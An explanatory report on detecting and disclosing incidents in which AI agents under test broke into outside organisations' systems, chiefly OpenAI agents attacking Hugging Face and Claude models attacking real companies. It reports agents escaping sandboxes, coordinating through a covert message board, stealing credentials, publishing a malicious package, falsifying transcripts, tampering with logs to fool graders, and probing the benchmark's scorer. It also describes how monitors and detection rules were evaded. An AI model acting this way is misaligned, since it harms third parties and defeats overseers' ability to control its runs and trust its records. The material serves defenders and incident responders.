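# Detecting, notifying and disclosing AI-driven incidents that cross organisational boundaries

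## What a cross-organisation AI incident is and who holds the evidence

In a cross-organisation AI incident, an AI system that one organisation runs or supplies takes unauthorised actions that reach another organisation's systems. The system is usually an agent, meaning a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Two sets of incidents made this a practical concern in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. The same month, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

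Much of the work after such an incident is familiar from computer security. Someone has to notice the activity, find out who caused it, tell those affected, meet the legal deadlines and publish an account. Unusually, the party that caused the intrusion in the 2026 cases was a well-known company that had not intended it, did not at first know about it, and had a long written record of it on its own servers.

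Access can be unauthorised under this definition without intent, damage or skill. An agent that logs in with a password somebody left on a public web page still has no permission to be there. Unauthorised access during testing also counts. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor that does not represent the OECD's official views, cites use during testing as part of the reason for listing such a case. Activity that stays inside the operator's own network falls outside the definition, however alarming it is.

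### The four roles

The operator is the organisation running the AI system when the activity occurs. The affected organisation is the one whose systems, accounts or data the AI reached without permission. An intermediary is a third party whose service the activity passed through, such as a cloud host, a software maker or a package registry (a public store that computers download software from). An evaluation vendor builds or runs test environments for an AI developer.

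The operator may not be the company that built the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs other companies' models in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one such test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute was the operator in that test, and Anthropic was the supplier. The operator is usually whoever could have stopped the run. For example, OpenAI's account of outside tests of its models describes an evaluation in which the institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and the institute itself halted the work and isolated the machines.

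An incident on one service can also involve two roles. In the Hugging Face case, the agents took over a container (a walled-off computing environment) that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud host. The customer was an affected organisation, and Modal, which says its platform was not compromised, was an intermediary.

### Three kinds of incident

How these incidents come about matters mostly because it determines who has the records and how willing they are to share them.

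Developers set models hacking exercises to measure how dangerous they could be, usually without the safeguards of the released product. If an exercise is not sealed off from real systems, the model can attack real companies. Nobody intends the intrusion, and the developer or tester has a transcript of the run, including the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Both cases described below are of this kind.

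A customer can misuse a provider's model to harm others. Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such attackers intend harm and have reason to hide, but the provider may hold part of the record and be willing to share it. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on private machines, no provider has a record.

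A deployed agent can exceed its permissions. For example, a firm might tell its purchasing agent to settle a disputed invoice, and the agent might find a supplier's password in an old email and log in to the supplier's accounts system. The operator in this example is an ordinary business, which probably keeps less detailed records than an AI laboratory. The two main cases offer less guidance for this situation, since both operators were AI developers with large archives of transcripts and staff able to search them. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, advises organisations that deploy agents or sign contracts involving them to check whether their agreements require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach their own.

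These can all look alike to the affected organisation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had connected the intrusion with OpenAI, raised the possibilities of a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. The intrusion actually came from a developer's own test.

### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems

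OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores agents on finding and exploiting software flaws. The intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model drove most of it, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by outside evaluators who spent six days on OpenAI's premises, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an unapproved channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

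Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets for its users. They gained full control of at least one underlying machine and administrator-level access to a connected cluster. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also altered one private repository, but the change never reached a release.

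The damage to customers was much narrower. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which lists five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark or a related one. The only customer records the agents read were operational metadata about search queries. Public models and published packages were unaffected.

Other companies were intermediaries in the incident. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used credentials exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two. The technical report names Modal and describes a storage platform it calls only "Organization 1". JFrog was an intermediary as a supplier, since the agents' traffic passed through JFrog software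 that OpenAI hosted itself. The agents also used public paste sites and screenshot services. OpenAI found no compromise of these platforms or of anyone's account on them, so they carried the activity without being affected organisations.

Accounts of the incident's severity differ a little. OpenAI called it unprecedented. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, gave a milder account in Fortune (2026). He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed. The simulated commands are good evidence that the agent avoided destroying things, but not that it showed much restraint otherwise, because the agents copied private code, took live credentials and created new workloads with high privileges. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and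 replace its secrets. The fairest short description is probably that the agents gained deep access, with little known loss of customer data.

### Claude models in tests run with Irregular

The second case is a group of incidents in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an evaluation vendor, built the environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the models' offensive actions in the real world to this access, which it describes as unintentional. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta and OpenAI were also involved.

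Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three organisations. The figure of three is now out of date. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and gave a fuller account of the damage:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the most aggressive run it also downloaded users' email addresses, pulled chat histories and deleted a user account.
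- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security vendors inspecting new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's systems, downloaded files and left a remote-control script there. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.
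- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. In July the company rated the Opus 4.7 incident as having the most serious impact, but in September it was most worried by Mythos 5 because of how that model had behaved. An organisation deciding whom to notify first needs the July ranking, which is based on impact.

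### Why the evidence is split

The operator holds the transcripts and the affected organisation holds the server logs, and each set of records contains information the other lacks. The server logs record which requests arrived, when, from what address and under which account, and what data left.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion from its own security records, but it needed the agents' logs to reconstruct the attack in detail. While stopping the attack, its responders retrieved some of those logs from an outside machine used as a staging base. The later timeline that Schneier quotes is based on these logs, which the company matched against records from its own platform. Few victims will be able to recover such logs, and even with them, Hugging Face listed the model as unknown in its first statement and had to infer the agents' purpose. It concluded that they were trying to steal the test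 solutions, and OpenAI's first statement gave much the same motive. METR's team, working from about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. That correction is useful to a company trying to establish which of its data an intruder was after, and it could hardly have come from server logs.

The operator's view is also incomplete. A transcript shows what the agent sent and received, but does not establish whose records were involved or what happened on the server after the session ended. During the Opus 4.7 runs, the model found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. The company that owns the server is best placed to determine who else had accessed it, though even it may not be able to.

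What transcripts do contain is also not fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to make it appear that they had run a different command. A small fraction of the agents' communication was also missing from METR's data. In July, Anthropic accepted that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, as Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards that answer despite considerable evidence against it, and that it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements. Investigators should treat a transcript as the agent's own detailed but possibly biased account, and check it against the server logs wherever the two overlap.

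Intermediaries and vendors hold the rest of the evidence. A registry can have records of who uploaded a package and which addresses downloaded it, a storage platform has any data the agents stored in an account, and a vendor may have network logs from the test environment. These records matter most when the operator's agent never dealt directly with the victim. Mythos 5 had no information that the security vendor existed until the vendor's scanner ran the package.

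Lowenstein Sandler argues that in both cases the party that caused the harm held the primary record and reviewed it only after an outside event prompted a review. This describes Anthropic well, since it began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure and the first two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published a statement before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, so the firm overstates its case when it adds that the affected companies in both matters did not identify the activity themselves.

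In an ordinary intrusion, the defender never sees the attacker's side of the evidence. Attackers route their traffic through other people's machines, erase what they can and do not answer questions. Investigators guess at the purpose from what the attackers took, and often never identify them. In a testing incident, a company with a security team holds that evidence. The defender can contact the company, which may well help, as OpenAI did by contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

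But the affected organisation cannot know this at the start. Hugging Face saw encrypted payloads, short-lived computing environments and control channels hidden on public services, which all look like precautions a criminal would take, and it reasonably went to law enforcement. Any evidence the operator hands over may also be used against it. Schneier asked publicly why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, its main anti-hacking law. An operator's lawyers will have considered the risk of such charges before the operator first contacts the victim.

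### Four delays

Organisations learn of the same incident on different days, so "how long did it take?" has several answers. We distinguish four intervals and illustrate them with numbers from an invented example.

Larch, an AI developer, is testing an agent. On 2 March the agent logs in to the systems of Quay, a freight company, without permission. On 12 March Quay's security staff find an account they did not create and declare an incident. On 20 March an engineer at Larch comes across Quay's name in transcripts and confirms that Larch's agent was responsible. Larch calls Quay on 23 March. The two companies publish a joint statement on 6 April.

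| Delay | Runs from | Runs to | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | First unauthorised access | Someone recognises it as an incident | 2 to 12 March: 10 days |
| Attribution delay | Recognising the incident | Knowing which AI system and operator caused it | 12 to 20 March: 8 days |
| Notification delay | The operator's knowing that an organisation was affected | Telling that organisation | 20 to 23 March: 3 days |
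| Disclosure delay | Knowing of the incident | Telling the public | 12 March to 6 April: 25 days for Quay; 20 March to 6 April: 17 days for Larch |

The disclosure delay has two values because the companies learned of the incident on different days, so anyone publishing a figure should state which company's date it is counted from. Recognition means a person's judgement that something unauthorised has happened. If Quay's software had raised an alert on 3 March and nobody had read it, the detection delay would still be ten days.

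Now suppose Quay had noticed nothing. Larch's engineer would be the first to recognise the incident, on 20 March, and the detection delay would grow to 18 days. The attribution delay would shrink to zero, because a transcript in Larch's own archive identifies the AI system and its operator. The notification delay would stay at three days. Larch could truthfully announce that it had identified the cause at once and told Quay within three days, even though its agent had first entered Quay's systems three weeks before the call.

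## Detection by the organisation whose systems are entered

An affected organisation starts with only its own records. In the example above, Quay's staff found an account that nobody at the company had created. Most detection works the same way but is more organised. A company keeps enough records for an unusual entry to show up in them, and has someone look at it in time.

### From a log entry to a phone call

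A security team begins by collecting telemetry, the records that computers produce as they run, such as logins, programs started, network connections and requests to a cloud provider. Software searches these records and raises an alert when it finds a pattern that someone has marked as suspicious, such as fifty failed logins in a minute. Nearly all alerts turn out to be harmless, so the next step is triage, deciding which ones deserve attention. An analyst or a program then correlates the alerts, grouping those that may share a cause, such as an odd login and a large download by the same account. If a group looks serious enough, the system pages a responder by phoning whoever is on duty.

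A failure at any one step can cause an organisation to miss an intrusion. Nobody can raise an alert about a machine that keeps no logs, and if an alert doesn't page anyone, it goes unseen until someone opens the dashboard.

Language models now do some of the triage. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), a summary of a post by the monitoring software company Datadog, describes how Datadog checks proposed changes to its open-source code. The company receives about 10,000 a week, and any of them could carry an attack. A filter selects the events that matter for security, and a language model labels each change benign or malicious, with an explanation. Malicious labels go to the central log system as alerts, which the incident team reviews. Datadog caught both attempts that an AI agent made on its projects. One had already run code, but other defences limited the damage.

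### How Hugging Face caught the intrusion

Hugging Face similarly used a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security telemetry. It credited the correlation of those signals with exposing the compromise.

Hugging Face published a less flattering account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Anzenna, a security vendor, quotes from its passage on detection. Several detection layers had raised signals, including the central log system and a monitor that watches running programs. Each signal was ambiguous alone, and the company's AI tools combined them into "a coherent attack signal". But the system did not raise the alert's criticality, so it never paged the on-call responder, and Hugging Face lost time in responding.

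Summaries of the report disagree about which step failed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that correlation failed, so the signals were never connected while the attack was running. This is probably a misreading. It conflicts with Hugging Face's first statement and with Anzenna's quotation, and Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* also concludes that correlation worked but failed to get a person's attention. A company that believed noze's version would buy better correlation software, whereas Hugging Face needed a better rule about when to call someone. It has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

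Hugging Face has not published when the alert fired, as Anzenna points out, so outsiders cannot tell how much the failure to page someone delayed the response. According to noze, the agents had full control of one machine at 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July, joined it to the company's private network at 21:23, and held administrator access to several clusters at 22:43. If the alert fired early that evening, responders who were paged promptly might have confined the incident to a single machine. Someone reading the alert on Monday morning would have found most of the damage done.

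CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, published the view that detection worked but came too late, after the intruder had read private data and taken keys. Detection does seem to have come too late to prevent that loss, but it did end the intrusion, since the last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

Hugging Face may have had an earlier chance to detect the intrusion. The agents began their attack on Hugging Face by trying to make one of its workers fetch forbidden addresses, and an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) refused every request. Kaspersky observes that security systems often log blocked attempts as merely informational, and argues that Hugging Face ignored these ones for several days. That seems too long, because Anzenna places the first 4,914 recorded actions, on 9 and 10 July, on other parties' machines,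 before the agents had touched Hugging Face. The advice to take blocked attempts seriously is still good, because hundreds of them, unlike a single one, show that somebody is still trying even though the control worked.

*AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reported a much earlier start, saying that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face's user accounts and infrastructure from 13 May. If that is right, Hugging Face had two months of possible warnings. But an article on a minor news site is weak evidence, and Hugging Face's reconstruction cannot confirm or refute the claim because it relies on logs from an outside machine that the agents took over only on 9 July.

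### What agent activity looks like

Most of what the agents did was familiar. Anzenna thinks a competent human tester would have recognised every weakness they used. Sophos, another security vendor, argues that AI did not change the pattern of exploitation, in which an attacker gets in through a flaw, steals credentials and uses them to move further. Both companies sell the sort of defence they recommend, but Hugging Face reached much the same view. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that agents let an attacker try far more routes and drop the failed ones faster, which leaves defenders with much more evidence to interpret.

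Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, covers 17,613 actions. Hugging Face could not have caught all of them, because many took place on other companies' machines. By noze's breakdown, 7,677 of the 17,613 fell on 11 July, the busiest day, or about five a minute. An ordinary network scan sends more requests than that in a second, but it repeats one kind of request, so a single rule can recognise it. The agents made varied attempts on several systems, so their traces were scattered across different logs.

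Speed alone is weak evidence that an intruder is an AI agent. Kaspersky reports that the agent gained administrator privileges within 13 hours, but adds that some human ransomware gangs also need only hours. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a faster intrusion, which the security company Sysdig recorded in May. An agent apparently did all the work after the initial break-in, and was copying a database in under an hour.

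Failed attempts are more useful to a defender because an agent makes so many of them. Kaspersky says a human attacker might test five routes where an agent tests five hundred. The volume also makes a successful attempt harder to spot, and at Hugging Face the one path that worked was hidden among thousands that had failed. Kaspersky suggests looking for errors that climb quickly in several places at once, reasoning that legitimate software rarely produces hundreds of login failures in ten minutes across four separate systems.

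The agents also worked from short-lived machines. According to Anzenna, each started with a fresh identity and nothing on disk, so the agent had to rebuild its tools every time. This defeats rules that count events by source. If a rule fires after ten failed logins from one address, an agent can make 300 failed attempts from 100 machines, three from each, without triggering it. Counting by target works better because the account or key stays the same while the machines change. According to both Anzenna and Kaspersky, the agents used a single key to register 181 devices on Hugging Face's private network, and no alert fired. A limit on registrations per key would have caught this.

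Traffic through reputable public services is the hardest of these signs to act on. The agents ran no servers of their own. According to noze, they used paste sites, file-sharing hosts, public datasets on Hugging Face itself, and more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service for capturing web requests. Many security products block destinations with a bad reputation, which would not catch these services. In the Sysdig case, the intruder's requests came from 11 addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a large network provider. Kaspersky recommends blocking public services that attackers often abuse. That is reasonable for a server that doesn't need them, but Hugging Face could not realistically have blocked its own datasets.

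Elastic, which sells security monitoring, listed some odder behaviours that Hugging Face's responders had noticed in the agents. The agents repeated commands that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds apart. They followed a skilled step with a malformed or pointless one, took routes no person would choose, and left encryption keys behind. Their searches included benchmark names. Elastic recommends using these behaviours as context for other alerts, not as rules that block activity by themselves.

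### Entries that nobody noticed

This picture of a noisy, persistent intruder comes mainly from an intrusion that a victim detected. In the Claude incidents, by contrast, the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. They would have had no warning from Anthropic or its evaluation partner either. Anthropic reported that neither knew the test machines had live internet access until extra monitoring revealed it in July.

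An organisation could miss such an entry for several reasons, although the public accounts do not show which applied. Each Claude run involved one agent, whereas hundreds joined the attack in OpenAI's test. An agent that logs in with a valid password looks much like an employee. A small organisation may also have nobody reading its alerts, and would then miss even an obvious act. One of the Claude runs deleted a user account, which normally leaves a clear record.

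So the list of signs above probably leans towards the noisy cases. Quiet entries are discovered mostly when an operator searches its own archive, and defenders learn little from them because the victim recorded or read so little. A company that tunes its detection only to high volumes of activity and failed attempts is preparing for the kind of agent it was already most likely to catch.

PyPI did better. Its automatic checks removed the malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it. PyPI had an easier decision than Quay would, since a package is a single object that a scanner can examine, and it is malicious or not regardless of who wrote it. Datadog's pipeline has the same advantage. Someone watching a company's servers has to judge a continuous stream of activity in which each step may be legitimate.

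An hour was still long enough for fifteen outside systems to run the package. If they did all belong to security vendors, the damage was small by luck as much as by design. One of the entries also happened through detection equipment, the leaky scanner. A scanner that runs unknown code should not hold credentials that would be useful to an attacker.

### How weak signals add up

Correlating signals exposed the Hugging Face intrusion. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can work even when each signal is weak on its own.

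Suppose Quay has 40 systems and its software examines each of them hour by hour. An intruder is present in about one system-hour in 10,000. One signal, a login at an unusual time, appears in 80% of system-hours with an intruder and 10% of those without, so it is eight times as likely when an intruder is present. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 10,000 by eight gives odds of 8 to 10,000, so the probability that an intruder is present is still only about 0.08%.

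The signal is useless for deciding when to wake someone. Quay accumulates 10,000 system-hours in roughly ten days. In that time the signal appears about 1,000 times for harmless reasons and perhaps once because of an intruder, so the night shift would receive about a hundred false calls a day.

Now add four more signals of the same strength, such as an unusual download or a new program on a server. If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds by eight again:

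| Independent signals present | Odds multiplied by | Probability of an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 64 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 512 | 5% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 29% |
| 5 | 32,768 | 77% |

Independence here means that, in hours without an intruder, one signal appearing does not make the others more likely, and that the same is true in hours with an intruder. Real signals often fail the first condition. For example, a botched software update could restart services, make accounts log in at strange times, move large files and start unfamiliar programs, so that all five signals appear together without an intruder.

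Suppose such an update affects one harmless system-hour in 100, and each signal still appears in 10% of harmless hours overall. Coincidence alone would produce all five signals together in only one harmless hour in 100,000, but the bad updates produce them about a thousand times as often. The probability of an intruder when all five appear therefore drops from 77% to about 0.3%. It is about 3% if bad updates affect one hour in 1,000, and still only 23% if they are as rare as intruders.

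Dependence between signals during an attack has the opposite effect, because an intruder who sets off one signal may be more likely to set off the rest. This effect is far smaller than a thousandfold change. In this example, it could raise the chance of seeing all five signals during an attack from 33% to at most 80%.

A team should therefore count causes rather than alerts. Five hundred refused requests from one misbehaving program are little more than one signal. When two products raise an alert about the same log entry, the second alert adds very little. The evidence is much stronger when a cloud provider records a stolen credential in use and a server records a strange program starting, because few innocent events would produce both.

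The calculation also leaves out how much damage an attack could do. With three independent signals, only about one call in twenty would be real. A company might sensibly accept that ratio for signs that someone is taking over a whole cluster, but not for an odd login to an unimportant system. Hugging Face's process failed at roughly this step, because its tools had classified an attack as likely but no rule turned that classification into a severity high enough to trigger a phone call.

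### Published rules and layers of defence

Several vendors published detection rules after the incident. Elastic's are the most extensive, and it recommends concentrating on four outcomes:

- a program that processes data or serves web pages starts a command line or a download tool
- something collects passwords or keys from a machine
- someone uses those credentials in an unusual way
- a recently created program, or one connected with AI tools, contacts an unusual destination

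All four would be worrying no matter who was responsible. Elastic warns that rules tied to a particular sequence of steps are easier to evade.

It is less clear how well the rules would perform. Elastic replayed the intrusion through its correlation tool using mock data drawn from public reports, and states that it does not claim to cover everything the agent tried. Such a replay can show that the alerts can be linked into a single incident, but not how often the same rules would fire on an ordinary day, which the worked example suggests is the figure a buyer most needs.

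Rules that look for AI itself seem less promising for this kind of incident. Security Arsenal, another vendor, offers rules that detect AI programs starting reconnaissance tools and unexpected traffic to services that rent out language models. But the models that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's side. Hugging Face's machines received only commands and files, so they did not have to run an AI program or contact a model. Elastic treats its own rule for connections to model services as background information, not as a sign of attack. Such rules make more sense for a company watching its own agents, which run on its own machines. Security Arsenal's rules also cover Python and Node.js, which are commonly used to run ordinary software, and the vendor tells users to tune the rules before relying on them.

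Anzenna's suggestions follow the evidence more closely. Its list includes an internal machine's credentials appearing at an outside address, far too many devices joining with one key, an account requesting tokens that belong to other accounts, and the creation of any container with control over its host. None of these signs requires reading the attacker's files, which helps because the agents encoded much of what they sent, and Hugging Face's first text scan of the captured logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets. Anzenna wrote the list knowing how this intrusion had worked, so the list is weaker evidence of what will detect future ones.

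No single rule has to catch everything if other defences back it up. One security lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that controls must be robust and independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. Several preventive controls worked at Hugging Face. Cloud permissions blocked every command that would have changed anything, the main database accepted connections only from approved places, and a policy on automated software builds stopped a malicious build.

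Anzenna draws a sharper conclusion from this, that the controls that held made an action impossible, while those that failed depended on someone or something noticing. This is true of the detection layers but not of every failure. A fixed database password and a credential with administrator rights on several clusters were also among the failures, and both were bad settings that would have been just as bad with perfect monitoring. In the detection layers, several tools recorded the attack separately, but they all relied on the same final decision about severity to alert a person, so when that step failed, none of them did. A direct alert from one tool to the duty phone, reserved for events as drastic as a container taking control of its host, would have been a real second layer.

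### Telling an agent from a human attacker

Hugging Face announced within days that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it had the agents' recovered logs. A company with only server records would have weaker evidence, because people also run scripts that repeat commands pointlessly, and an agent's designer can remove habits that would identify it. A person may also direct an agent step by step, in which case the records will show signs of both.

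Who or what the intruder is hardly matters for detection. Stolen credentials that appear at an outside address warrant the same alarm whoever holds them, and a responder who waits to classify the intruder before acting wastes time.

Whether the intruder is an agent can make some difference to containment. Anzenna describes the agents returning to earlier leads and switching to new channels as old ones closed. A defender who shuts off one account at a time, watching in between, may only prompt the next attempt, and with hundreds of agents working in parallel this could continue for days. Cutting all the access at once disrupts service more, but it is probably the safer choice when the intruder appears to be an agent.

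The signs can also help a company decide whom to contact. If an intruder's searches contain the name of an AI benchmark, the intrusion may be the result of a test that has gone wrong, so the security team has good reason to contact AI developers as well as the police.

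## Detection by the organisation running the AI

The operator starts with far better information than the organisation its agent enters, because it holds the transcripts. Yet Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack, and each time the work continued or soon restarted. Anthropic held full transcripts of its models' break-ins, the oldest from January, but found none of the break-ins until after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

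### What the operator can see

An operator has three sources of warning: alerts from its networks and login systems, automated monitors that read the agent's reasoning, and later review of stored transcripts.

Network and identity alerts work much as they do at an affected organisation. They cover connections, logins, new accounts and requests for permissions, and they don't depend on what the agent writes about itself. However, they reveal little about the agent's purpose, and a test of hacking skill produces plenty of suspicious connections. They also work poorly when an agent misuses a service it has permission to use. OpenAI's agents sent much of their traffic through Artifactory, the JFrog software that OpenAI hosted so that test machines could install packages. Some of this traffic probably looked like Artifactory fetching packages.

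OpenAI was also lucky that the agents went on to attack its own research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, those attacks set off the final alert, on 19 July, but played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The report describes no internal alert about the intrusion while it was under way. Without the later attacks, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

A reasoning monitor is an automated system, usually built around another language model, that reads an agent's reasoning (its "chain of thought") and actions and flags signs of misconduct. Agents often write their intentions plainly. One OpenAI agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", which is clearer than a network alert would be. But a monitor can miss what the agent doesn't write, and it can only flag runs it is connected to.

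Agents may also tamper with the record. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or logs to fool automated graders, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. METR did find small falsifications in transcripts. Both findings can be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate log that the agents could not reach, which is sensible in any case.

Later review can draw on everything on record, and investigators can repeat it with better questions as they learn more. But it cannot stop an attack, and it covers only the transcripts that someone selects.

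### Why developers watched tests less closely than products

Both companies ran these tests without the filters that would have blocked hacking. OpenAI's coding product, for example, has an optional "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks risky actions before they run. When OpenAI later tried this mode on runs from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions.

This explains why nothing blocked the agents, but a monitor could still have raised an alarm without changing a model's score. There was probably no alarm because the developers trusted the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a test runs. There seems to be little reason to monitor a test if nothing inside the sandbox is real. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

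OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, states that the company monitored reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. LLMBase describes the coding monitor as reviewing each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, with about 1,000 conversations triggering alerts of moderate severity. Extending that system to these evaluations would have helped less than the 30-minute figure suggests, because the 30 minutes begin only when the interaction ends. The Claude runs that broke into outside systems each lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

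Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviews 5% of its runs and six of them contain a break-in, the sample has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of including at least one of the six.

Deadlines may have contributed to inadequate monitoring at OpenAI. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times passage about two employees who emailed executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time. Marcus is a harsh critic of the company, but the newspaper's reporters had seen the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees gave the warning.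 The claim that OpenAI added no new protections afterwards rests on the word of the two employees, whom the newspaper did not name.

### OpenAI's early signals

The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory, the package store, asking whether any other agent had it. Others found the note and replied, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began using the store to exchange messages.

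Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom the team told. The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board.

If a rule had treated forbidden internet access as a security incident, the team would have had to report it, and someone would have had to check what agents had been doing online. That check might have found activity on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent used somebody's exposed Hugging Face token, a kind of password for programs, on 13 May. On 26 May, agents in another experiment found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected with the July intrusion, but the company could have warned Hugging Face six weeks before the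 intrusion.

These entries also support Cross's report of activity from 13 May, which had looked thinly sourced. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) similarly reports that agents hijacked user accounts in May and searched Hugging Face for vulnerabilities. OpenAI confirms the use of accounts but not the search for vulnerabilities.

Waiting may also have let the model that later drove the attack learn to use the board. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a conference talk by OpenAI to date the training of this "highly persistent" model to 11 June. During training, the model had access to Artifactory and to messages from earlier models. Closing the board in May might still not have been enough, since OpenAI found agents improvising other channels during training too.

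On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones succeed. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

This is the hardest of OpenAI's decisions to defend, because the alert had worked and the diagnosis was correct. The staff seem to have accepted that a hacking test explained the hacking. They needed to ask whether the test allowed isolated agents to coordinate with one another, which it did not. Agents had also gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before and created two administrator accounts, which the responders apparently did not find. If the responders had been required to pause the run and inspect every system it had touched, they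 would have had a good chance of finding those accounts.

The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July and caused an outage. Staff investigating it on 5 July found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and add-ons that could run commands. They took the system offline, preserved its storage, revoked credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

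The response was competent, but it treated the incident as a software flaw. Patching closed one route to the internet, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a reason to look for another. By 12:56 UTC on 6 July, the rebuilt system had rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

The leaders in charge still did not know about the message board eight days after on-call staff had identified it. A stricter rule would have named one person to approve the restart and required an explanation of the agents' behaviour as well as a fix for the flaw. The preserved storage probably contained much of the evidence.

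At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took full control of an underlying machine. If staff had been required to clear the alert or pause the runs within 30 minutes, the pause would have come about two hours before the agents reached those secrets. It would still have been too late to protect Hugging Face, and responders did not connect the incident to that company until the next day, when they matched stolen credentials.

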